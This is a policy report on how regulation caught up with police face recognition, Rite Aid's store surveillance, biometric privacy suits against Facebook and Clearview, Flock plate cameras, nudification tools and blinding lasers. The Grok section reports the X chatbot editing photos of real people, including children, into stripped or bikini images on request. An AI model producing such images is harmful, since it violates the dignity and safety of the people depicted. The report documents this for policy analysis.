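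In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Face recognition software had matched his driver's license photo to a man on security video of a 2018 theft from a Shinola watch store. According to BridgeDetroit, a local news site, police then showed six photos to a Shinola employee who had seen the video but not the theft, and the employee picked Williams. The ACLU, quoted in Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false match.

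Detroit bought the software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy. In 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, adopted a policy that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, banned live use, and barred arrests based on a match alone. The policy did not prevent the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. She was eight months pregnant when police held her for ten hours over a carjacking she had nothing to do with. As with Williams, police put her picture in a photo lineup after the software returned her as a possible match, and a witness picked it, so the match was formally not the only evidence against her.

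The 2019 policy did not address how a face recognition match biases a lineup. Because the software picks out faces that resemble the culprit's, a witness who sees one of them among five other photos will tend to choose it, even if it is someone else's. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup". The witness appears to confirm the match but is mostly responding to the same resemblance the software found.

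Detroit began to close this gap after Woodruff sued. In August 2023 the police chief, James White, barred officers from putting images found by face recognition in lineups and required two captains to review warrants, Insurance Journal reported. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition Presentation to BOPC* (2024) shows that by March 2024 witnesses viewed photos one at a time and the officer showing them did not know which photo was the suspect's.

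Williams's own suit, which the ACLU had helped him bring in April 2021, ended on June 28, 2024. The city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the new rules:

- Police may not seek a warrant on a match and a lineup identification alone. They need further independent, reliable evidence.
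- They may not even hold a lineup until such evidence links the person to the crime.
- If anyone is charged, prosecutors must receive a report on the search. It has to describe flaws in the suspect's photo and state how many other pictures of the matched person were in the database.
- The department must audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023.

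It helps a defense lawyer to know how many other photos of the matched person are in the database. There may be several, and if the software found only one of them similar to the suspect, the match is weaker than it looks.

The department had already adopted some of these rules, so the settlement's most important addition may be its enforcement clause. For four years, the city cannot weaken the rules, and Williams's lawyers can return to court if police break them. After the clause expires in June 2028, the police commissioners could relax the rules.

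### Evidence from Detroit since 2024

Detroit's detectives now rarely use face recognition. According to BridgeDetroit, the police department ran 115 searches in 2020, about 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department attributes the fall to the new rules. Violent crime in the city also declined, but by far less than the 91 percent drop in searches from 2023 to 2025. In 2020, 60 percent of searches produced a possible match, but only one of the nine in 2025 did, either because the department's analysts have become more selective or because they have had worse photos to work with.

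No wrongful arrest in Detroit since Woodruff's has become public. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such cases can take years to emerge and nine searches a year would produce few mistakes under any rules. The audit's findings would be more informative, but the police department did not supply them when it told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was finished. The department also keeps no count of how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) recorded no searches in breach of policy that year up to April 12, but that figure is self-reported.

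Williams said he would have preferred that police "not use it at all", and Ramis Wadood, one of his ACLU lawyers, told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches should be zero. The Michigan State Police, who run searches for local forces across the state, argue that a ban would slow investigations and leave examiners comparing photos by hand. The settlement does not bind them or any other force in Michigan.

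### Seventeen known arrests

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom American police were publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after false face recognition matches. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed that July in a Florida suit, added Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office had extradited and jailed for nearly three months. At least two more cases have appeared since. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another arrest in Jacksonville, and a Kentucky man, Alain Vizcay Osorio, is suing over his arrest for a check fraud he did not commit.

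Many of these people lived far from the crime. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds there. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the thief to a national mailing list. Someone on the list, whom police never identified, ran a search and sent back her name. A rule on how officers run searches would not have covered that person's search, but Detroit's rule on warrants would have covered the case because it concerns the evidence. Angela Lipps of Tennessee also spent about six months in jail, after police in Fargo, North Dakota, relied on a match. She sued in September 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

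The ACLU's Florida complaint on behalf of Robert Dillon describes one failure in detail. A man had tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen. The sheriff's office ran a face recognition search on the photo and reported a "93% match" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The restaurant's manager picked him from a lineup, though she had not witnessed the whole encounter. She also described the culprit as a regular customer. License plate readers had no record of Dillon's cars in the county around that date, and he had told the detective by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the detective left both facts out of his warrant application. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

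The sheriff's policy said that a match was not an identification. The ACLU of Maryland notes that in most of the known cases, police had received a similar warning and made the arrest anyway. A Washington Post investigation of eight cases, summarized by Fortune (2025), found officers who treated the software's suggestions as facts, including one who called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Seven of the eight people were Black. Police and suppliers can fairly reply that the detectives failed, since the software only finds similar faces. But detectives failed in the same way in Detroit, Florida, Maryland and North Dakota, so a warning on the printout is evidently not enough.

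The seventeen known wrongful arrests are few compared with the many thousands of searches police have run, and supporters of the technology once described Williams's case as an isolated mistake. Nobody knows the true rate, because many defendants never learn that a search was run and cases surface slowly. Kimberlee Williams's arrest became public after almost five years, and Christopher Gatlin's in St. Louis after more than three. The count may also miss people with no alibi, who are less likely to be cleared and might plead guilty.

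Victims' lawsuits have had mixed results. A judge called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her case against the officer who prepared the warrant, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's suit proceed, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. If other judges agree, detectives elsewhere will have a personal reason to look for more evidence. Indiana has written a rule like Detroit's into state law.

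### Rite Aid's false matches

Shops in the United States can use live face recognition with their own watch lists. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid did so in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission's court complaint, described in WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The system alerted staff when a customer resembled someone the company had listed as a suspected shoplifter or troublemaker. For years, nobody outside Rite Aid knew much about how it used the software.

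Rite Aid had filled the list with tens of thousands of low-quality images, some from security cameras and social media, VentureBeat reported. The system produced thousands of false matches. It matched some customers to suspects from thousands of miles away and flagged the same listed person in several places. The FTC found that the company had not tracked how often alerts were wrong or adequately trained the employees who acted on them. Staff followed innocent customers around, searched them, ordered them to leave, called the police or accused them of theft in front of friends and family. In one store they searched an 11-year-old girl. The harm fell most heavily on Black, Latino, Asian and female shoppers.

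On December 19, 2023, the FTC announced an order that bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Shoppers received no money, but the company had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, a remedy that EPIC praised in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. If Rite Aid returned to such systems, it would have to monitor them for risks to customers.

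Rite Aid disputed the allegations. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*, it described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended before the FTC began to investigate. Rite Aid had switched the system off in the month that Reuters published an investigation of it, so the FTC's order did not stop any ongoing use. The company then went bankrupt and closed its last stores in October 2025, less than halfway through the ban.

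The order matters beyond Rite Aid because the FTC did not need a law about face recognition to bring the case. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the agency relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It could bring the same case against any retailer that runs a face recognition system carelessly. Other retailers now have a list of the specific failures that got Rite Aid into trouble, but a shop that avoids them may still scan everyone who comes in.

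### Illinois's law of 2008

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act after Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with their fingerprints, went bankrupt and left people wondering who would buy the data. The law applies to fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of "face geometry". Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data and may not sell it.

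People can sue a company that takes their data in breach of these rules. The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are higher. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people need not prove any further injury. The harm of an unwanted faceprint is hard to value in money, and few people would hire a lawyer over it alone, but fixed damages let a lawyer bring one suit for millions of people.

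The law combines early and late regulation. Legislators passed it about two years before Facebook introduced its photo tags and nine years before Clearview AI was founded. They were thinking mainly of fingerprints, but their wording covered both companies' technology. The law lets a company build whatever it likes if it gets consent, so it is not a capability red line. Nobody checks for consent in advance, so the law takes effect mostly through suits over data that companies have already collected.

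Still, the threat of a suit has kept some products out of Illinois. Google left Illinois and Texas out when it released an app feature in 2018 that matched selfies to faces in paintings. Sony would not sell its face-recognizing robot dog in Illinois. To that extent, the law's defenders can say it prevents violations as well as punishing them.

Businesses complain that the damages bear no relation to the harm. Many suits concern employees who clock in with a fingerprint, and in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan could count as a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain with about 9,500 affected workers, estimated that it might owe $17 billion. Legislators responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery per company. The law exempts government agencies and their contractors, so it gave Illinois residents no protection against face recognition searches by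 the police.

### Facebook's two settlements

Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over its photo tags. The company argued that the state's biometric privacy law exempts photographs, but the courts accepted that a faceprint computed from a photograph can be a scan of face geometry. Facebook offered $550 million to settle in January 2020. The judge doubted that this was enough, and the company raised the sum to $650 million, which he approved in February 2021.

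The class had about 6.9 million people, so damages of $1,000 each could have come to nearly $7 billion. Facebook settled for roughly a tenth of that. About 1.6 million people filed claims, and each stood to receive at least $345. Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off by default and to delete the faceprints of class members who did not consent. Nine months later it shut the feature down for everyone.

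Texas has a similar consent law with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and none did for more than a decade. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta in February 2022, after Facebook had announced the shutdown, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. The money went to the state rather than to users. It was the largest privacy settlement a single state had obtained, and equaled about three days of Meta's revenue that year.

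The contrast between Illinois and Texas suggests that who may sue matters as much as what the law forbids. Private lawyers in Illinois sued while Facebook was still collecting faceprints. Texas obtained more than twice as much money but had to wait for an attorney general who wanted to bring the case.

### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

In May 2020 the ACLU and groups representing survivors of domestic violence, immigrants and sex workers sued Clearview under the Illinois law over the photos it had copied from the internet. A settlement two years later permanently barred Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database. Clearview also agreed not to serve any customers in Illinois, including the police, until 2027.

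Under the settlement, Clearview could keep selling to police in the other 49 states and to federal agencies, which were the customers it wanted. Its lawyers said the settlement required no material change to its business. A state privacy law had ended sales of a face search engine to private buyers nationwide but had little effect on sales to government.

A second group of suits, on behalf of people across the country whose photos Clearview had copied, also ended in a settlement. The company could not afford large damages, so it offered the class a 23 percent stake in its future value. The stake was worth about $52 million at the company's valuation of $225 million, and the victims will be paid more if Clearview does well. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025 over the objections of 22 state attorneys general, who complained that it did not stop Clearview from collecting faces.

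European regulators issued tougher orders against Clearview, at least on paper. Campaign groups filed complaints in five countries in May 2021 under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law (Fortune, 2021). Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. France fined it again in 2023. In September 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it 30.5 million euros and threatened up to 5.1 million more if the violations continued (Fortune, 2024).

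Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom, found in a joint investigation with Italy's IrpiMedia that Clearview had not paid a single euro by April 2025. The company maintains that EU law does not apply to it because it has no customers there. European regulators have little to seize, since its offices and money are in the United States. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers under a provision of Austria's Data Protection Act, according to PPC Land. The managers could face prison if convicted. By then Clearview claimed to hold more than 60 billion images, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). It is unclear whether prosecutors have acted.

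The fines may have helped keep Clearview from selling in the EU, but they have not removed Europeans' faces from searches by American police.

### What the delay cost and what it taught

| Case | In use from | Remedy | Years | Money for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit police | 2017 | Settlement, June 2024 | 7 | $300,000 to Robert Williams |
| Rite Aid | 2012 | FTC order, December 2023 | 11 | None |
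| Facebook, Illinois | about 2011 | Settlement approved, February 2021 | 10 | At least $345 per claimant |
| Facebook, Texas | about 2011 | Settlement, July 2024 | 13 | None; the state received $1.4 billion |
| Clearview, Illinois suit | 2019 | Settlement, May 2022 | 3 | None |

For most of these years, the products worked as their owners intended while people continued to be harmed. Detroit police arrested Woodruff three years after arresting Williams, whose suit was still pending. Defenders of waiting can answer that some of the delay was needed to learn what to forbid. Detroit's experience supports that argument surprisingly well, because the city did write a rule early. In 2019 the commissioners foresaw that officers might arrest people on a match alone and banned that, but they did not foresee that officers would add a worthless lineup and consider the match confirmed. The better rule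 came from reading the case files of people whom police had wrongly jailed.

That argument is weaker for Rite Aid. The company could have tested the accuracy of its alerts in 2012, and it didn't take eight years of searching customers to learn that blurry photos produce bad matches. Clearview's copying was recognizable as a legal problem as soon as journalists described it in January 2020. Secrecy delayed the remedy in both cases, and requiring the companies to disclose their systems would have shortened the delay without a ban.

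Enforcement after harm also depends on people who know they were harmed and can prove it. Williams learned about the match because detectives showed him the photos, but a Rite Aid customer whom a guard followed around the store had no way of knowing that software was the reason. Someone who stays away from a protest for fear of cameras has no arrest to sue over. The Illinois law partly solves this problem by treating a scan without consent as an injury in itself. A regulator such as the FTC can also investigate without waiting for a plaintiff, but neither route covers police surveillance that makes no mistakes.

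The evidence is mixed on whether products become too entrenched to remove. Detroit had spent almost $2.4 million on face recognition by 2022 but still cut its searches to nine a year, and Facebook gave up a feature that had run for a decade. Both had other ways to do their work, whereas Clearview has no other business and is still adding faces to its database.

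## License plate cameras and sexual deepfake tools: bans adopted after wide use

In November and December 2026, three American city councils voted against police license plate cameras already installed on their streets, and a European Union ban on AI tools that undress people in photos took effect. Both products had been in wide use for years.

### How Flock's network works

An automated license plate reader photographs every passing vehicle, converts the plate number to text and stores it with the time and place. Police can look up where a car has been or ask for an alert when a particular plate appears. EFF calls this mass surveillance because the cameras record every driver, whether or not anyone suspects them of a crime.

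Flock Safety, founded in Atlanta in 2017, first sold its cameras to neighborhood associations, then to police departments. It leases the cameras for a yearly fee and stores the data itself, so even a small department can afford a few. A department can let other Flock customers search its records, and one that shares them nationally can search the records of other departments that do the same. Each new customer makes the network more useful to the others, which helps explain how quickly it spread. By May 2025, one officer could search more than 83,000 cameras at once.

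A council that approves a few dozen cameras to find stolen cars may also be giving officers in other states a record of its residents' movements.

### Searches for immigrants and in an abortion case

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had run thousands of Flock searches related to immigration enforcement. ICE had no contract with Flock, but its agents could ask local officers to run searches for them. The site also reported that a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records that EFF published later showed deputies had opened an investigation into the fetus's death and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

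San Francisco had a similar problem. Its police had 415 Flock cameras by September 2025, and the SF Standard, a local news site, found that they had let agencies outside California search the data 1.6 million times. At least 19 searches were marked as related to ICE, but the true number could be higher because the label depends on what the searching officer wrote. Agencies in Georgia and Texas, which severely restrict abortion, had also searched the data.

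California has prohibited police from sharing plate data with out-of-state or federal agencies since 2016. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California demanded an audit and penalties for employees who had broken the law. San Francisco police reportedly said they had ended outside access but did not explain how other agencies had obtained it. The case weakened the usual argument for keeping the cameras under strict rules, because the police were already bound by a strict rule and had not followed it.

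### San Diego, New Bedford and Providence

San Diego's police had used Flock license plate cameras since 2023. Under a local law called the Trust Ordinance, the city council reviews the city's surveillance tools every year and can withdraw permission for any of them. On October 21, 2026, a council committee voted to end the use of Flock, but the full council still had to approve the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*).

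The deciding votes came after a scandal in the police department, whose internal affairs unit had used the cameras to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that council members Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert then withdrew their support, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. Campillo said the tracking "calls the entire program into question". A third member, Stephen Whitburn, had changed sides in October. All three had voted for the cameras in 2025.

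The police replied that they had used the cameras in six internal cases, and that their rules allowed this to investigate specific allegations of misconduct. If that is correct, the officers broke no rule, and the council was objecting to how much its own rules allowed.

On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0 against Flock, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, a local community group. Mayor Todd Gloria had already said he would not veto the decision. The council left dozens of other police surveillance tools in place. It withdrew permission for plate readers but did not ban them permanently, so a later council could approve them again at an annual review.

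License plate cameras in New Bedford, Massachusetts, were shut off in August 2026, and in September the city council passed a temporary ordinance to keep them off. At that point Councilor Shane Burgo wanted "tangible" regulation, not a permanent ban, according to Lennon's *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown* (2026). The council later passed a ban anyway. Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed it, and the council overrode him 8 to 3, as The Providence Focal's *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026) reported on November 25. Mitchell accused the council of "throwing the baby out with the bathwater".

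The city council of Providence, Rhode Island, voted 9 to 3 on December 3 to ban any camera, software or database that automatically captures or searches plate information or other vehicle locations for police purposes. Ahlquist (2026), in *Providence residents debate ALPRs at Council meeting*, explains that the city would have to cancel its Flock contract but could still use the technology for tolls, parking and traffic enforcement that state law expressly authorizes. Mayor Brett Smiley has promised a veto (The Providence Focal, *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers*, 2026). An override needs 10 votes, one more than the ordinance received (News Radio 920 AM, *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras*, 2026).

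### The police case and the cost of removal

Opponents of the Providence ban call the cameras an important law enforcement tool. Witnesses to a shooting or a hit-and-run often remember a car better than a face, and a plate can lead detectives to the car's owner within minutes. An alert can also help officers stop a stolen car or find an abducted child. These uses are plausible, but the size of the benefit is disputed. Flock has claimed that its technology helps solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. A criminologist who worked on the study behind that claim later said that police records were too incomplete to support such an analysis.

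Most of this benefit does not depend on letting police in other states search the data. A council could keep the cameras, delete records after a few days and share them only case by case. This would preserve most local investigations and prevent many of the searches that caused the outrage. But it would not have stopped San Diego's police from tracking one of their own officers, and it depends on police obeying limits that San Francisco's police ignored.

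Removing cameras already in use is harder than banning a tool that police barely use, as city councils did with face recognition. In San Diego, where detectives had relied on the cameras for three years, the city has until February 1, 2027, to take them down, according to Ludy (2026), in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*. New Bedford could stop more easily because its contract had already expired. The six misconduct cases in San Diego also show how police find new uses for a database once they have it, and each new use gives another part of the department a reason to defend it.

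Removal may not last either. About a decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, which were supposed to help manage traffic. Public opposition ended the program, but the city later authorized smart streetlights again. The council revoked that authorization 5 to 2 on the night it voted against Flock. A city's decision also doesn't remove the cameras of neighboring towns or private associations, which may still record its residents when they drive past.

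### The first warnings about sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video, made with AI, that shows a real person naked or having sex. Reddit users began sharing such videos of actresses in late 2017. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude let anyone turn a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies kept circulating. That year Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, reported that 96 percent of those it found online were pornographic.

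Legislators therefore knew in 2019 what the tools did and whom they hurt. Virginia and California passed laws on sexual deepfakes that year, but the laws covered people who made or shared the images and did not restrict the tools. Collingridge's dilemma does not explain the delay in banning the tools, because the early evidence was good and the apps' names made their purpose obvious.

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, and President Trump signed it in May. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to let people report such images. Platforms must remove an image and its copies within 48 hours of a request, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints advice to victims from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On May 20, 2026, Newsroom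 America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites about complying with the act.

The 48-hour rule helps only people who know that an image exists. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for such material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, but that count includes old search results that no longer lead to any image. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. For another 22, pages placed a link to an undressing tool beside the member's biography or portrait, so a visitor could make a new image. A removal request can't prevent this, because it applies only after an image has been posted.

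### The Grok scandal

Small, little-known websites had offered to digitally undress people in photos for years. At the end of 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, began doing something similar in public. Users asked it to edit photos of other people, including children, so that they appeared in bikinis or otherwise stripped. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn write on the technology site Techdirt that Musk promoted the trend by asking Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini. As reports about images of children spread, he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences".

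X announced changes to reduce the spread of the images, but Politico reported that the changes did not apply to people using Grok's own assistant, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). Police have since arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases after X reported them. Other people are suing xAI, the Musk company that makes Grok, saying it should be liable for the images. In July 2026, xAI sued a user.

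xAI and its users disagree about who is responsible for an image, the person who asked for it or the company whose software produced it. A law that punishes only the person who asks leaves the company little reason to block the request.

### Banning the image and banning the tool

The United Kingdom began by banning the images. A law of June 2025 made it an offense to create a fake intimate image of someone without their consent or to ask someone else to create one, but ministers had not brought the offense into force when the Grok scandal broke. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* credits the scandal with prompting them to act. The offense took effect on February 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Use and Access Act including new intimate image related offences*.

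Parliament then banned the tool. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers something for use in creating fake intimate images can go to prison for up to three years. The offense covers anything a reasonable person would consider to be for that use, so a developer cannot avoid liability just by claiming it has another purpose. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use on people who had not consented. Company directors who agree to the offense are also liable. The offense took effect on June 29, 2026.

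The same act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). A separate offense covers tools that generate child sexual abuse images. Possessing such a tool is enough to commit the offense, and the maximum sentence is five years, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offense appears not to have taken effect yet.

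The European Union targeted the tools themselves. Its law on online platforms already let the Commission investigate X over Grok, and the Commission began doing so in January 2026. But Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that this law covers platforms and search engines and may not apply to a standalone undressing app. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that legislators saw a gap in the law and an opportunity to fill it.

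The Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify the AI Act, provided the opportunity. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no such ban. In March 2026, the Council added one and the Parliament adopted a similar position, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The two reached a provisional deal in May, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reported, and the Parliament approved it in June.

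The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds the ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The ban treats suppliers and users differently:

- A company may not supply a system that is intended to make such material.
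- Nor may it supply a general-purpose system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

The rule on general-purpose systems would apply to a chatbot like Grok if its safeguards were too weak. Suitable safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and correcting reported misuse. The preamble says companies may still develop the underlying ability to generate or manipulate images, so the EU ban is narrower than a full capability red line. The British offense comes closer because it covers making the tool as well as supplying it.

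*Addition to the AI Act*, an April 2026 policy brief from AlgorithmWatch (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), supported the EU ban but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses. The ban's final text excludes cartoons, nude art that does not realistically depict an identifiable person, and uses that the person shown has explicitly agreed to, such as trying on clothes virtually. It also allows medical use in an emergency when the patient cannot consent.

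Minnesota is an example of the risk they described. Its legislature also banned "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick has no sympathy for the company or the apps, but he thinks the law is so broad that it probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Bans on tools are more prone to this problem than bans on images, because the same software can produce both abusive and lawful pictures.

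### From scandal to statute

| Law | Main target | Adopted | In effect | Time from Grok scandal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing the image | Signed May 2025 | Removal duty from May 2026 | Adopted before the scandal |
| UK offense of creating images | Making the image | June 2025 | February 6, 2026 | About five weeks |
| UK offense of supplying tools | Making or supplying the tool | April 2026 | June 29, 2026 | About six months |
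| EU ban | Supplying or using the tool | July 8, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | About eleven months |

The table counts from January 1, 2026, but counting from DeepNude's release in June 2019, the British ban on tools took seven years and the European ban almost seven and a half. Most of the delay therefore came before the scandal, when the victims were mainly people targeted one at a time through small websites.

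The Grok scandal only partly explains how quickly the bans followed. The British government had announced in December 2025, before the scandal reached its height, that it would ban undressing tools. In both London and Brussels, legislators could add the ban to a bill already under discussion. Without those bills, the bans might have taken a year or two longer.

### The first days of the European ban

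The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited undressing websites still opened in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The one that had gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

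To avoid harming anyone, the researchers tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. No site rejected the picture for its content. Eight began to undress the figure and six displayed a nude result, all without payment. Because the picture showed nobody real, the test did not prove that any site had broken the ban. It did suggest that the sites rarely check for consent beyond asking users to tick a box or dismiss a warning. Under the regulation's preamble, tools built for this purpose should have reliable proof of consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photos or let researchers test them legally with pictures donated by volunteers.

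The ban has been in force for only a few days, which is too short to judge it. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing tools, and violations carry the AI Act's highest fines. But Austria's Green party said the Commission had promised to enforce the ban from the first day, and complained that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce it (Grüne, 2026). Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

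Fines may also have little effect on a small site based outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues therefore want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to share responsibility, since an undressing site can hardly make money without them. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on Google and Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. Pressure on these companies could make the sites harder to find and less profitable. It would do less to restrict the software itself, because at least two of the sites sent photos to a model labeled Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download and run.

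## Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons: bans sought by treaty

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers built to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in war. Since 2013 campaigners have sought a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but governments have not agreed to one. Both campaigns sought their bans through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that deals with each kind of weapon in a separate protocol.

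### The campaign against blinding lasers

*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memo by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, recounts how close blinding lasers came to the battlefield. Several countries had laser weapon programs, and China and the United States were developing lasers specifically to injure eyes. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned in 1995 that manufacturers were about to produce and export them on a large scale, and expected one to cost no more than an ordinary rifle.

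The ICRC had been building its case since 1989, when it held the first of four meetings with military, legal and medical experts. Its public campaign used photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War. Because no existing treaty mentioned blinding lasers, its lawyers relied on the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies.

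Military officials had a more practical reason to agree. The experts predicted that rich countries would have these lasers to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years before repressive governments, terrorists and criminals got them too. According to Human Rights Watch, this prediction helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

The United States had invested in blinding lasers and at first opposed a ban. In September 1995 its defense secretary, William Perry, renounced the use of lasers designed to blind permanently. Later that month, at the Vienna conference negotiating the protocol, US delegates said they would join the emerging consensus if the protocol did not restrict lasers for targeting, measuring distance or disabling optical equipment. Sweden had already offered such assurances when it proposed the ban, saying that no modern military would accept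 limits on laser technology in general. The United States could therefore accept the ban without giving up its other military lasers.

### What the laser protocol bans

States adopted the protocol on October 13, 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. It prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It leaves several other lasers legal:

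- rangefinders and lasers that guide weapons to a target;
- dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and which US forces used in Iraq;
- lasers that blind someone permanently as a side effect of another military use;
- lasers intended to kill.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, calls it "morally bizarre" to allow a laser that kills but not one that blinds. The protocol does not forbid states to develop or manufacture blinding lasers, so it is narrower than a capability red line. Its test depends on the designer's purpose, but a laser built to destroy gunsights can also blind the soldier looking through one. A government could therefore evade the ban by describing a blinding weapon as a device for attacking optics.

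States nonetheless appear to have obeyed the protocol. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, reported that no party had violated it and that no state had used a blinding laser in armed conflict. No confirmed use appears to have become public since. Human Rights Watch said in 2015 that nobody had ever produced the weapons, but this is harder to check because the protocol provides for no inspections.

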